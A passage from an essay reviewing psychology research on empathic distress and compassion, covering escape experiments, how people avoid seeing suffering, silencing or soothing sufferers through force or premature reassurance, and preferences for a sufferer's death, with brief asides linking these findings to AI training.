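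However, these students only said what they would do in an imagined situation. They also rated their compassion after choosing how much to help, so some may have adjusted the rating to match the choice. A student who picks two heavily overlapping circles for her brother may mean only that they are close and that she owes him a bed. The result for near strangers makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but these correlations can't establish that oneness causes helping.

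The idea of merging with another person is also unclear. Miyazono and Inarimori discuss the philosopher Joshua May's objection that people who feel compassion are unlikely to believe they exist in two bodies. A woman who offers to take Elaine's place must also think of Elaine as someone else. Miyazono and Inarimori suggest that the helper instead comes to see herself and the other person as members of one group, as a football supporter does when calling the team "we". She then helps because Elaine's welfare is part of "our" welfare. They consider this motive altruistic at the level of the individual but egoistic at the level of the group.

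The dispute matters for self-other overlap training because, if Cialdini and colleagues are right, greater overlap may lead to more help, as supporters of the training hope. But the overlap could be of two kinds. Seeing another person's pain could hurt me, in which case I can end the hurt by leaving. Or I could count her injury as a loss of my own, which it would still be after I left.

In the Elaine experiment, the women who thought Elaine was like them may have felt at one with her, as Cialdini's account would suggest. Yet 10 of the 11 who could have left took the shocks in her place. Their sense of oneness can't have been only discomfort at watching her pain, because leaving would have relieved that. So if oneness explains why they helped, it must have made them care how Elaine fared when they were no longer watching. Making a brain or a network respond similarly to "my pain" and "your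 pain" does not guarantee such concern.

### How far to trust small experiments

With 11 women in each group, one woman deciding differently would have changed her group's helping rate by nine percentage points. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference among the women who could leave, of whom 2 helped when Elaine seemed different and 10 when she seemed similar. A standard exact test gives a probability of about 0.002 that chance would produce so uneven a split. The effect of being able to leave is less certain among women who thought Elaine was different. In that case, 2 helped when they could leave and 7 when they could not, with a probability of about 0.08.

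The claim that the exit made no difference to the compassionate women is even weaker. The counts of 10 and 9 are compatible with a true effect anywhere from 22 percentage points less helping to 40 points more, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect in which the exit led one compassionate person in five to leave instead of helping. Later experiments found the same pattern, which supports the claim, but most of them came from the same research group and had similarly small samples.

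Many experiments in this tradition, including Toi and Batson's, use written instructions to raise or lower compassion. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) pooled 177 comparisons of such instructions from 85 papers. People told to imagine the sufferer's feelings reported 0.68 standard deviations more compassion than people told to stay objective. But most of this difference seems to come from the instruction to stay objective, which lowered compassion by 0.45 standard deviations compared with no instruction. The instruction to imagine the sufferer's feelings did not raise it significantly.

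The participants labelled "high empathy" therefore probably reacted much as people normally do, while the "low empathy" participants were holding themselves back. This makes the escape results more encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that many people who see a single person suffer feel enough compassion to stay without any prompting. In a preregistered 2018 experiment by McAuliffe and others, 166 people who received no instructions rated their compassion at an average of 5.67 on a seven-point scale. Even those who tried to stay objective averaged 5.07.

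The effect also seems to be larger in smaller studies. In papers led by Batson with 20 or fewer people per group, those who imagined the sufferer's feelings reported between 0.55 and 2.11 standard deviations more compassion than those who stayed objective. In the comparisons McAuliffe and colleagues list with at least 100 people per group, the difference ranges from 0.13 to 0.69. Different procedures may explain some of this gap, but small studies also produce more extreme results by chance, and journals have tended to publish the striking ones.

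More compassion doesn't necessarily produce more help, either. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) used 280 students to repeat a 1986 experiment by Jim Fultz and colleagues. The original experiment gave women a chance to help a lonely stranger, and varied how they were told to listen to her story and whether anyone would know if they refused. Women who felt more for her helped more, even when nobody would know. In the new version, the listening instructions and the promise of anonymity mostly changed participants' reported feelings and beliefs as expected, but neither had a significant effect on helping.

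McCauley and colleagues call the replication partly successful because students who felt more compassion helped more. But the compassion may not have caused the helping, since kind people may both feel more compassion and help more. The same doubt applies to the 1983 escape experiments that sorted participants by the feelings they reported. The replication also did not test the main prediction of the escape design, because it did not let participants escape the stranger's suffering.

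The evidence is stronger for distress than for compassion. Distressed people often take an easy exit, which is consistent with common sense, the model and the experiments, although the exact percentages are unreliable. It is plausible that compassionate people ignore the exit, because 10 of 11 women volunteered for electric shocks, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to stop watching. Researchers would need a much larger sample to tell whether the exit has no effect on compassionate people or a modest one.

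### Offering a cheaper way to the suspected goal

The method is useful well beyond electric-shock experiments, whatever one thinks of their results. To learn what a motive aims at, one guesses a goal that could explain the behaviour, offers an easier way to reach it, and sees whether the behaviour changes. Frank could do this with concert tickets, and a researcher could test a machine by giving it another way to earn its reward.

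To test a suspected motive, an experiment has to offer an easier alternative to helping that satisfies that motive but not its rival. Calling an ambulance for Elaine would not have worked as a test, because it would have satisfied both a woman who wanted relief from her own distress and a woman who wanted Elaine to be safe. Participants also have to believe that the alternative works, which is why Stocks and colleagues promised to erase their memories. Finally, helping has to be harder than the alternative. If helping Elaine had meant pressing a button, even a woman who cared nothing for her might have pressed it instead of getting up to leave.

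A person who keeps helping when there is an easier way to reach a selfish goal probably wasn't helping for that reason, but could still have another selfish goal that nobody has thought to test. A person who takes the easier way may also have felt some compassion, but not enough to accept the shocks.

These experiments also gave the women a chance to leave only after they had seen Elaine flinch, when any feelings they would have for her had already begun. Outside a laboratory, people who expect to be upset can often avoid seeing the sufferer at all.

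## Avoiding the sight and thought of suffering

People can avoid someone else's suffering in at least four ways. They can leave or stay away from the place where it is happening, choose not to find out what has happened, turn their attention elsewhere, or come to see the sufferer as unimportant, undeserving of help, or fine. Suppose a woman knows that a homeless man usually sits outside her station. She can use the other exit, or skip a newspaper article about a hostel that closed. If she has to walk past him, she can look at her phone. If she looks at him anyway, she can tell herself that he chose to live this way.

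All of these can spare her distress, but they can also save her money, time or effort, so avoidance alone doesn't show that she finds the man's suffering painful.

If a woman takes another exit to avoid seeing a man who is suffering, her motive is especially hard to identify. Unlike Batson's participants, she hasn't refused to help anyone, so she may feel little guilt. She also doesn't feel the compassion that might have made her stop if she had seen him. So even someone who would help him if she saw him can want to stay away.

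### Why sympathy gives people a reason to look away

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, explains avoidance as a result of how the brain learns. He proposes that people have a "Sympathy Reward", a signal in the brain that makes it pleasant when a friend or an admired person seems happy and unpleasant when that person seems to suffer. This is a human counterpart of a coupled reward. Byrnes lists five ways in which the signal can fail to respond to real suffering:

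- The observer isn't thinking about the other person.
- The observer notices the other person but doesn't instinctively see a person, for instance because a deformity draws attention away from the face.
- The observer sees an enemy, whose suffering then feels good.
- The observer sees someone unimportant, which weakens sympathy without removing it.
- The observer believes that the other person is doing well.

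Leaving, not asking and turning one's attention away are all ways of not thinking about the other person. The other items on the list are kinds of reinterpretation. Byrnes's main claim is that people are motivated to cause these failures, because each stops or weakens the unpleasant signal.

Shutting one's eyes is often not enough to relieve distress. Byrnes argues that if only the sight of a large spider were unpleasant, people could feel better by closing their eyes while the spider stayed where it was. He suggests that the brain also produces the signal when someone believes that a spider is nearby, or that a friend far away is suffering. People who want relief therefore have to control what they think about as well as what they see.

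Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate because others would admire them for it, and that anxiety pulls their attention back to what they would rather ignore. Love and a general interest in other people may also contribute. His account relies on a hypothetical brain circuit, but researchers can test whether people avoid seeing or thinking about others' suffering without knowing how the brain produces that motive.

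The psychologist Jamil Zaki (2014), in *Empathy*, describes distress as only one of several reasons people avoid empathy: it can make them suffer, but it can also cost them money, take up their time or get in the way of competition. He says people also seek empathy out because it can be pleasant, bring them closer to others and make them look good.

### Shoppers who changed doors

In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman tested whether people go out of their way to avoid a charity collector. Over four weekdays in December 2009, they placed Salvation Army collectors at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. The collectors always rang a bell. Half of the time, they otherwise kept silent and avoided eye contact. The other half of the time, they tried to make eye contact with each shopper, wished them a merry Christmas and said "Please give today."

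| Collectors | Passages through the main doors | Donors per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door, silent | 4,847 | 7.4 | $30 |
| Both doors, silent | 4,682 | 12.4 | $63 |
| One door, asking | 4,049 | 11.5 | $51 |
| Both doors, asking | 4,084 | 19.0 | $91 |

When a single collector stood silently at one main door, the researchers counted 2,563 passages through it. When she asked aloud for donations, they counted 1,728, almost a third fewer. Traffic through the other main door hardly rose. The researchers realized too late that shoppers could also use a side door by the recycling area, where nobody had been counting, and inferred that the missing shoppers had gone that way. In 2013 they returned and counted shoppers at the same times of day and week with no collector present. Traffic through the main doors barely varied between the matching periods, so the drop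 was probably not just due to her asking at quieter times.

Asking aloud also raised donations by 69% when a collector stood at one door, even though fewer people passed her. Andreoni and his colleagues compare the shoppers who stayed away to dieters who avoid chocolate cake. These shoppers know that a direct request would lead them to give more than they had planned, or to feel guilty about refusing. A purely selfish person would have no reason to make the detour, because he could walk past and give nothing.

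However, the shoppers may have been avoiding social pressure, which Andreoni and colleagues accept could also explain their results. The collector was also not suffering herself, and the people who needed the money were somewhere else. The experiment shows that people avoid requests, but only suggests that they do so to avoid feeling empathy.

People may also avoid the sight of suffering because they want to avoid blame. Byrnes discusses the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", a joking name for the observation that people who involve themselves in a problem are blamed for not solving it, while people who stay away are not.

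The effect was smaller in a second experiment, at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska, reported in *Fair Weather Avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2014). A young man stood at one of two doors and sold one-dollar pins for a little-known kidney charity. On days with normal temperatures, 53.8% of customers came in through the other door, compared with 48.8% when he wasn't there, so about one in ten of those who would have used his door avoided it. On a day when the temperature fell to about −18°C, the difference almost disappeared. The seller was there for only one hour that day, but the result makes sense if most of the customers who avoided him on normal days had only a mild wish to do so.

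### Choosing what to hear

People can also avoid someone's suffering by choosing what they learn about it. Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994), in *Empathy Avoidance*, let participants choose between two versions of a homeless man's appeal, one of which was designed to arouse compassion. Some participants knew that they would soon have a chance to help him and that helping would demand a lot of them. A second group expected that helping would demand little, and a third did not know that they would be asked to help. The first group chose the moving version less often than either of the others.

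The participants seem to have avoided feeling compassion because they foresaw that it would make them want to help. If they had wanted only to avoid being upset, knowing about a demanding request should have made no difference, because the appeal would have been just as sad for those who expected no request.

Distress might still explain part of the result. Someone who can help with little effort can easily end any distress the appeal causes, so they have less reason to fear hearing it. But this doesn't explain why people who knew of no way to help were also more willing to listen.

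### Looking at a face without sharing the feeling

A person who can't leave or avoid the information can still decide what to attend to. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, had participants choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. In the first study, both decks led to photographs of child refugees. Participants were told to feel what the child was feeling and write a sentence about it if they chose one deck, and to write a sentence about the child's age and gender if they chose the other. Across eleven studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck 35.5% of the time, and less often as the task went on.

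Writing down a child's age is easier than describing her feelings, so the third study made the two tasks more alike. Participants wrote three words about the emotion of an angry-looking adult whichever deck they chose, but they were told to share the emotion for only one deck. They chose that deck 41% of the time. In another study, participants said how much money would make them indifferent between the two decks. On average, they valued a hypothetical offer of $2.00 for empathizing the same as $1.61 for staying detached.

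Cameron's team then tested whether people were avoiding unpleasant feelings. In a study of 206 people, some saw only angry faces and others only happy ones. They chose the empathy deck 35% of the time for the angry faces and 34% for the happy ones. Sharing a stranger's happiness shouldn't hurt, so the participants who saw happy faces must have had some other reason to avoid the empathy deck. The researchers think the reason was effort. Participants generally rated the empathy deck as harder work, and those who found it especially hard chose it less.

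In two further studies, the researchers gave participants invented feedback about their ability. Those told they were better at empathizing than 95% of people chose the empathy deck about half the time (48% and 51%), so they no longer avoided it. Those told they were better than only half of people chose it 22% and 33% of the time. However, the feedback also made empathizing seem less stressful and annoying, so these two studies can't show whether people avoid empathy because it takes effort or because it is unpleasant.

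Compassion can be tiring too. In the *Caring is Costly* studies, people avoided compassion when they had the choice and rated it as more taxing than sharing another's feelings, though they avoided it less for people close to them. Teaching someone to feel compassion instead of distress might therefore make others' suffering less painful to see, but still leave them with a reason to avoid it.

### Changing one's view of the sufferer

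People who don't look away from suffering can still decide that there is less to feel sorry for. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes two experiments by Cameron on this. In the first, 173 participants read about a homeless man who needed help. Some read that drug addiction had made him homeless, and others that the cause was an illness he could not control. The experimenters then told participants that they would see a video of his appeal, and used a warning about earlier viewers' reactions to influence what they expected to feel. Expecting the appeal to be emotionally demanding led people to see the man as having less of a mental life. They may not have wished him any harm, since an appeal is easier to ignore when the person making it doesn't seem to feel much.

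Blaming victims can work in a similar way. The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people want to believe in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent victim threatens this belief, and people can protect it by deciding that the victim is at fault. Wanting to keep a comforting belief isn't quite the same as wanting to stop sharing the victim's pain, though a person may want both.

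People also help less when they think a victim is responsible for the problem, but they may sincerely think that responsibility matters, so this alone doesn't show that they have distorted the facts. To show that people reinterpret a sufferer for their own comfort, researchers have to keep the facts about him the same and change only how burdensome it would be to feel for him. Cameron came close to doing this with the warning about the video.

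### Whether people who feel more distress avoid more

If distress causes avoidance, people who feel more of it should be more eager to get away. Grynberg and López-Pérez (2018), in *Facing others’ misfortune*, showed 78 people a two-minute film in which a father talks about his two-year-old son, who is dying of brain cancer. Participants who felt more alarmed, troubled and upset agreed more strongly that they had "wanted to disappear from the situation". The correlation was moderate (0.34).

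Distress was unrelated to participants' answers to two other questions, about not wanting to be associated with the child. Those questions may have been about the wrong person, because participants saw the father and, if they wanted to avoid anyone, it would have been him. A more practical measure also gives little support to the idea that distress leads to avoidance. Participants could leave an email address to receive news of the boy, and 44% did. More distressed participants were slightly more likely to do so, although the difference could be due to chance.

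In the survey, distress also had a correlation of 0.51 with blaming others. But participants reported how they usually deal with bad events in their own lives, so the result doesn't show that they blamed the father. People who often blame others for their own troubles may simply be more easily upset.

Hortensius, Schutter and de Gelder (2016), in *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency*, studied people who are prone to distress. Participants watched one-second clips of a woman who either fainted or stood up normally, and pressed a button when a green dot appeared. In the first experiment, which had 30 participants and no bystanders in the clips, both people prone to distress and people prone to sympathy responded faster after the woman fainted than after she stood up.

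The results were less consistent when other people walked past the woman. In the second experiment, proneness to distress did not significantly predict whether bystanders slowed people down. The third used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how ready 20 people's hand muscles were to move. In people prone to distress, this readiness fell more as the number of bystanders rose. In the fourth, 50 people watched while remembering either one number or three. When they had three to remember, those prone to distress slowed down more if bystanders were present.

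These results would fit the idea that distressed people act when only they can help and hold back when someone else might. But the clips with bystanders always came in the second half of the fourth experiment, when participants may have been tired or bored. More importantly, pressing a button more slowly is very different from refusing to help, and nobody in these experiments could help the woman or leave her.

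### Rats that retreated and rats that helped

Some of the other explanations for avoiding suffering, such as saving money or protecting a reputation for kindness, don't apply to rats. Rice and Gainer (1962) hung a rat from a hoist and prodded it with a sharp pencil if it didn't squeal and wriggle. Other rats pressed a bar that lowered it to the floor. But Rice (1964), in *Aiding behavior vs. fear in the albino rat*, reported rats that retreated from a distressed rat instead of helping.

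More recent experiments have mostly looked at helping. Chen and colleagues report that when free rats could open two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other food, most freed the cagemate first. *In search of prosociality in rodents* reviews 80 studies, 37 of which used helping tasks. All 37 involved something unpleasant, such as a tube, water or an electric shock, so the helpers may always have been relieving their own distress as well.

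Fear could explain why some rats retreat and others help. *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors* pools earlier experiments on rats and mice and reports that animals often helped when they caught another's pain (an effect size of 0.998) but hardly did so when they caught its fear (0.110). Each figure is based on only five records of helping, so the exact values mean little. Still, a frightened animal has good reason to stay away from whatever is frightening its companion, so it may retreat more for its own safety than to stop sharing the other's feelings.

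Removing distress can also stop rats from helping. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats given an anti-anxiety drug did not free a trapped cagemate, though they still opened a tube to get chocolate. They were able to open the door but apparently no longer had a reason to do it for another rat. Together with the results on fear, this suggests that rats need some distress to help, but that too much can make them retreat. Hoffman's idea of over-arousal describes something similar in people.

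### Distress, effort or expense

People might avoid sufferers mainly because empathy takes effort or because helping costs money, and most of the studies can't rule this out. The Boston shoppers could have been trying to keep their money or avoid an awkward moment, as well as trying to avoid feeling for the poor.

Laboratory games provide better evidence that money isn't the only reason. In these games, one player receives money and decides how much to share with a stranger. Andreoni and his colleagues describe experiments in which many players gave up part of the money to leave the game. A player who cared only about money would have stayed and shared nothing. Those who paid to leave must have wanted to avoid some feeling, though the feeling may have been guilt, since the stranger wasn't suffering.

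The best evidence that people avoid empathy because of the effort is that they avoided sharing the feelings of happy faces, even though the feeling was pleasant and nobody asked for help. But distress could still add to avoidance when the suffering is real. A photograph of an angry stranger is unlikely to upset anyone much, so Cameron's team may have compared two conditions with almost no distress in either. In their last study, participants could choose to empathize for ten seconds or for three, and those who chose the longer time felt more upset. Effort and distress increased together, so either could explain a preference for the shorter time.

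Cameron's experiments with the homeless man test distress more directly, because they changed how much distress people expected to feel. A better experiment would use real appeals that differ in how upsetting they are but take the same time and effort to understand, and would tell participants that nobody will ask them for help. If they still avoided the more upsetting appeals more often, effort and expense could not explain the difference.

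Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to treat distress as one reason people avoid paying attention to a sufferer, alongside effort, expense and guilt. How much distress contributes probably varies a great deal. A parent at a child's hospital bed may find the child's pain almost unbearable, while someone choosing between decks of cards may mostly want to finish the task.

### A surgeon who shuts out pain and a relief worker who rests

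Avoiding the thought of suffering sometimes helps the sufferer. Suppose a surgeon has trained herself not to think about how much her patient will hurt after an operation. If she felt the pain of every cut, her hands might shake, or she might stop too early. Byrnes warns that someone too eager to make a person feel better now may leave that person worse off later. The surgeon's detachment lets her complete an operation that will hurt the patient at first but benefit him in the long run.

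The same habit can become an escape once she leaves the operating theatre. If an operation has gone badly, she may send a junior colleague to see the patient to avoid facing him. She again avoids his pain, but now he loses the attention of the person who knows most about what went wrong.

Batson's method suggests a way to tell which of these aims matters more to her. Suppose the hospital offered to stop telling her how her patients were doing after they went home. If she shuts out their pain in order to operate well, she should refuse, because she needs to know which operations fail. If she mainly wants to avoid feeling bad, the offer should appeal to her. Her aim also shows in what she still pays attention to, since a good surgeon can ignore a groan while closely watching the patient's blood pressure.

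A relief worker who sleeps for eight hours is a harder case. She escapes the suffering for that night, and the people in the camp are no better off while she sleeps, but over a month she may treat more people than if she had worked until she collapsed. Before she goes to bed, she can tell a colleague which child needs medicine at six. A worker who only wanted to get away would have less reason to do that or to come back in the morning.

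Some ways of calming oneself may also weaken concern for the person suffering. In Grynberg and López-Pérez's survey, people who usually accept bad events, or turn their thoughts to something pleasant, felt less distress about the father and his son. They also felt less concern for them (correlations of −0.49 for acceptance and −0.61 for pleasant thoughts). The pooled studies of emotion regulation described earlier found a slight link in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether calming oneself generally weakens concern. If it sometimes does, a surgeon can't rely on her feelings to remind her of the patient, and she may need a fixed time to visit the ward, even on days when she would rather not go.

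## Silencing or soothing the sufferer instead of helping

An observer can stay with someone who is suffering and stop their crying, or make them feel better for a few minutes, without addressing the cause. The woman who told the fallen cyclist that his leg looked like nothing may have done this. Responding to the sufferer can also do harm, whereas looking away leaves them no worse off.

Nobody perceives another person's pain directly. An observer hears a cry or sees a grimace, which is the signal. From the signal she infers the person's felt state, and she often has to guess at the person's welfare, which includes things that neither of them can see yet. (A language model trained on people's ratings also has only signals to go by.) She can intervene at any of these levels:

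| Sufferer | Changing only the signal | Changing the felt state | Improving welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baby with an ear infection | Cover her mouth | Rock her until the pain bothers her less | Have a doctor treat the infection |
| A child who has lost a favourite toy | Threaten to send him to his room if he cries | Talk about happy things | Help him look for it |
| A patient who has found a lump | Change the subject | Tell her it is probably nothing | Examine the lump |

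Improving someone's welfare often also reduces their pain and their outward signs of it. When a baby's ear infection clears up, her ear stops hurting and she stops crying. The reverse is less reliable, since a baby with a hand over her mouth is still in pain, and a baby who falls asleep in her father's arms still has an infection. But rocking her does her some good, unlike covering her mouth, because it soothes her pain, and being in pain is itself part of doing badly.

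Silencing a sufferer may not relieve the observer much if, as Byrnes argues, merely believing that someone is suffering also hurts. A father who has muffled his daughter's cry may also have to persuade himself that she was only fussing before he feels better. Reassurance can more easily change the observer's own belief, because a doctor who tells a patient not to worry may come to believe that nothing is wrong.

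### Parents who use force to stop a baby crying

For *Infant crying and abuse* (2004), Reijneveld, van der Wal and colleagues asked the parents of 3,259 Dutch babies in 1997 and 1998 what they had done to stop the crying. The anonymous questionnaire, which parents returned in a sealed envelope, listed smothering, slapping and shaking among 20 other actions, such as carrying the baby or giving it a dummy. Of the parents of six-month-olds, 3.4% had shaken the baby, 1.9% had slapped it and 1.6% had smothered it, and 5.6% had done at least one of these. "Smothering" can cover milder acts than the word suggests. For instance, the Japanese study *Bonding Impairment as an Explanatory Link between Unplanned Pregnancy* asked mothers how often they had covered a crying child's mouth with a hand or a cushion.

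Parents who had at some time judged the crying excessive were more likely to have done one of these things (6.1%, against 2.2% of other parents). The amount of crying seemed to make no difference. The rate was 3.4% for babies who had cried more than three hours a day on more than three days of the past week, about the same as for the rest. Reijneveld and colleagues conclude that the parents' perception matters more than how long the baby cries.

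This would fit the idea that parents act on their own distress, but the comparison is weak. Only 146 babies cried that much, and five of their parents had used force. The researchers also measured crying over one week but asked about force at any time since birth. And a parent who has slapped a baby has a motive to remember its crying as excessive.

Silencing can become a habit because it works at once. *Abusive head trauma* (2010) examines 29 cases in which someone confessed to violence against a baby with bleeding between the brain and the skull. In 55% of these cases the person had shaken the baby repeatedly, ten times on average, and 62.5% of the repeated shaking (which would be about 10 people out of 16) happened because it stopped the crying. People under criminal investigation may prefer to say that they wanted quiet than that they wanted to hurt a child. Still, their accounts describe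 a simple kind of learning, in which quiet rewarded the shaking and made it more likely the next time, even though the baby's injuries may have been getting worse.

All these adults wanted the crying to stop, but perhaps for different reasons. A mother may be worn out, furious with the baby, or afraid of what other people think. *Prevalence of Self-Reported Shaking and Smothering and Their Associations with Co-Sleeping* found more smothering in Japanese households where grandparents lived with the family, and suggests that carers there worry about disturbing relatives or neighbours.

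Batson's method could help to separate these motives. Earplugs would satisfy a father who can't bear the sound, but not one who is worried about the neighbours. If the neighbours were away, only the second father would be satisfied. An exhausted father might want only for someone else to take over for the night, and an angry one might shake the baby whatever anyone offered him. Nobody seems to have run such a test, and the surveys recorded what parents did, not what they would have accepted instead.

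*Antecedents of maternal sensitivity during distressing tasks* (Leerkes, Supple and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to measuring motive. The researchers showed videos of crying infants to 259 women expecting their first child, while sensors recorded the women's heart rate and sweating. The women also reported their feelings and beliefs about crying. When the babies were six months old, the researchers watched 211 of the mothers during three tasks designed to upset their babies. Mothers who had reacted to the videos in a negative, self-focused way responded less sensitively to their own baby's distress. This self-focused reaction was more common among women who had a strong physical response to the videos and regulated it poorly.

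Since the researchers measured these reactions before birth, a difficult baby can't have caused them. But in earlier work Leerkes and colleagues found that anger, anxiety and negative beliefs about crying tend to occur together, which makes it hard to distinguish hostility from a wish for relief. An insensitive mother also isn't necessarily violent. Distress isn't the only obstacle to good care, either. The team cites evidence that depressed adults find crying less urgent and are less inclined to respond to it.

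A parent who is about to lose control does better to put the baby down somewhere safe and leave the room for ten minutes. This is an escape, and the baby goes on crying, but it is much safer than silencing her. Her crying will also tell the next person who comes in that something is wrong.

### Distressed parents who punish or play down a child's feelings

Researchers often use a questionnaire to study how parents respond to older children's distress. It describes a situation, such as a child losing a prized possession and bursting into tears, and asks parents how likely they are to react in various ways. *The Tuning in to Kids parenting program delivered online improves emotion socialization* quotes some of the options. A parent can help the child think of places to look, distract him with happy talk, tell him that he is overreacting, or get upset with him for being careless and then crying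 about it.

Eisenberg, Cumberland and Spinrad (1998), in *Parental Socialization of Emotion*, describe punitive reactions as reducing parents' exposure to their children's negative emotions, or parents' need to deal with those emotions. One example is telling a daughter that she will have to go to her room if she starts crying. Whether the daughter holds back her tears or is sent away, her mother doesn't have to see her cry.

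A child who learns to hide distress may still feel it, as the boys who watched Eisenberg's sad film seem to have done. Eisenberg and colleagues discuss a possible explanation from the psychologist Ross Buck. He hypothesized that if parents regularly punish a child for showing emotion, the child comes to associate emotion with punishment, and so feels more anxious in emotional situations while showing less. The child would then look calmer, and the parents would find it harder to tell how he feels.

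Harsh reactions don't always quiet a child, however. *Parental coping with children's negative emotions* (2001) reports observations of 57 preschoolers at play. Children expressed emotion more intensely and found it harder to get along with others if their parents both reacted harshly to negative emotions and became distressed by them. *Parents' reactions to children's negative emotions* (1996) found that older children whose mothers played down their feelings tended to be less socially competent and to cope with problems by avoiding them. Fathers' reactions were related to little that the study measured.

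The preschool study is more relevant to empathic distress, because the link between harshness and the child's emotions depended on whether the parent was distressed. But influence probably runs in both directions, since a child who screams over every lost toy will distress his parents more and use up their patience sooner. The researchers also can't tell from a questionnaire what a parent who says "you're overreacting" hopes to achieve. Sometimes the child is overreacting, and some parents may say it for the child's sake because they believe that negative emotions are bad and that children should learn to control them.

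### Doctors and nurses who reassure too early

Doctors can respond to a distressed patient in ways that keep the patient from saying more. *Key communication skills and how to acquire them* (Maguire and Pitceathly, 2002) calls this blocking. A doctor may reassure the patient before finding out what the main problem is, explain the distress away as normal, talk only about physical symptoms, change the subject, or try to cheer the patient up. According to the review, doctors typically discover only about half of their patients' complaints and concerns. Patients hold back partly because of blocking and partly because they don't want to burden the doctor or seem ungrateful.

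Maguire and Pitceathly give several reasons for it. Doctors fear releasing distress that they can't handle, making the patient feel worse, running out of time, and threatening their own emotional survival. The last of these sounds like empathic distress. The fear of making the patient feel worse is concern for the patient, though it may be mistaken, and the worry about time may be concern for other patients who are waiting.

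Nurses behave in similar ways. Wilkinson had 54 nurses each record conversations with a new cancer patient, a patient whose cancer had come back, and a patient receiving palliative care. The nurses generally did little to help patients talk, and found the patient with a recurrence the hardest. How they communicated seemed to depend less on training than on the atmosphere the ward sister created, their religious beliefs and their attitude to death. *A systematic review factors effective communication* also lists nurses' fear of their own death as an obstacle, along with a focus on tasks and conflict among staff. A nurse who changes the subject because she is thinking of her own death is protecting herself, but she isn't necessarily sharing the patient's feelings.

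Reassurance can also mislead the person who gives it, because they may see the relief but not see it wear off. In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004) recorded two consultations with each of 95 people in remission from breast or testicular cancer. Doctors gave some form of reassurance in 97% of the consultations. The patients' anxiety fell immediately after the first consultation but had returned to its earlier level by the next one.

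Among the patients who were most anxious to begin with, anxiety tended to rise between appointments if the doctor had offered a lot of unprompted reassurance, such as "you look well", and to fall if the doctor had offered little. Stark and colleagues compare this to a phobia, in which avoiding the feared thing brings temporary relief but makes the fear last. They didn't assign patients to different amounts of reassurance, so doctors may have said more to people whose anxiety was going to get worse anyway. The reassurance was true, as far as anyone knew, because these patients' cancer was in remission. It failed to help them because their problem was the anxiety, which a kind remark relieved only briefly.

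The doctors gave no more unprompted reassurance to anxious patients than to calm ones, which counts against empathic distress as their main motive. If they were reassuring patients to soothe themselves, they should have done it most when the patient was upset. However, the anxious patients may have hidden their anxiety well. In *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations*, a small pilot study of people with incurable long-term conditions, clinicians responding to distress were about three times as likely to make room for the patient to say more as to close the subject. But *Advanced cancer patients’ understanding of prognostic information* found that cancer doctors were less likely to raise important questions about prognosis with patients who appeared distressed. That may be tactful at one visit, but if it happens at every visit, the patient may never hear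 what she needs to know to plan the time she has left.

### Preferring that the sufferer die

Death is the most extreme way to remove a bad feeling, because it ends a person's suffering and every sign of it, along with everything else in the person's life. In *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, Jenkins (2019) tested whether empathy makes people more willing to accept a sufferer's death. In her first experiment, 203 people named either a friend or someone they had seen but never met, and then read a story about that person in a terrible accident. In one version, the person has a terminal illness, lives in constant, excruciating pain, and can't get out of bed when the sheets catch fire. Participants rated which outcome would be better, on a scale from falling debris killing the person instantly (1) to firefighters carrying the person out alive (7).

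They leaned more towards rescue for strangers (4.56 on average) than for friends (3.95). Two further experiments varied other things:

| What varied | More empathy or visible suffering | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or stranger (203 people) | 3.95 | 4.56 |
| Imagining the victim's experience or watching from above (220 people) | 3.90 | 4.51 |
| Victim conscious or knocked unconscious (167 people) | 3.82 | 4.74 |

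Jenkins used the first experiment to check whether participants' preferences came from wanting the story to stop upsetting them. The analysis separated participants' own feelings (their discomfort, how much they felt the victim's pain and how sorry they felt) from their estimates of the victim's pain before, during and after the fire. People who judged the victim's pain to be greater leaned towards wanting the victim to die. People with stronger feelings of their own leaned slightly towards rescue, the opposite of what we would expect if they wanted to escape their distress. One participant wrote that they would be better off if the friend were saved, and that they found it hard to imagine a world without her.

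This is evidence against the simplest distress-based explanation, but the two groups of questions don't match the distinction between distress and compassion very well. Feeling sorry for someone is closer to compassion, and an estimate of someone's pain isn't a feeling. The participants also had little to escape from, since the story was over whichever ending they preferred. They might choose differently at a bedside, where one option means watching someone suffer for weeks.

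The third experiment reveals the most about what empathy motivates people to do. In one story, a shark attacks a man called Dave, and the same blow either knocks him sideways or leaves him unconscious. His injuries are otherwise the same, so his life after a rescue should be much the same too. Yet people were noticeably keener to have him rescued if he was unconscious. They seem to have given a lot of weight to what he was feeling at that moment, even though a few minutes of pain, however severe, matter little compared with the rest of his life.

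Jenkins suggests an evolutionary reason. Suffering usually accompanies damage, so a creature that is moved to reduce its relatives' suffering will usually keep them alive, even if it responds only to the suffering. When suffering and damage don't occur together, the creature still responds to the suffering. If she is right, concern for another person, like concern for oneself, can lead someone to relieve suffering without addressing the damage. A doctor who feels strongly for a patient may be drawn to whatever makes the patient comfortable today, even if it does some harm to the patient's long-term health.

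Preferring death wasn't necessarily a mistake in these stories, though, since someone in constant agony with no prospect of recovery may want to die. One participant asked whether the woman in the fire still enjoyed time with her family and what she herself wanted, which the story didn't say.

### Pain relief, sedation, lies and secret drugs

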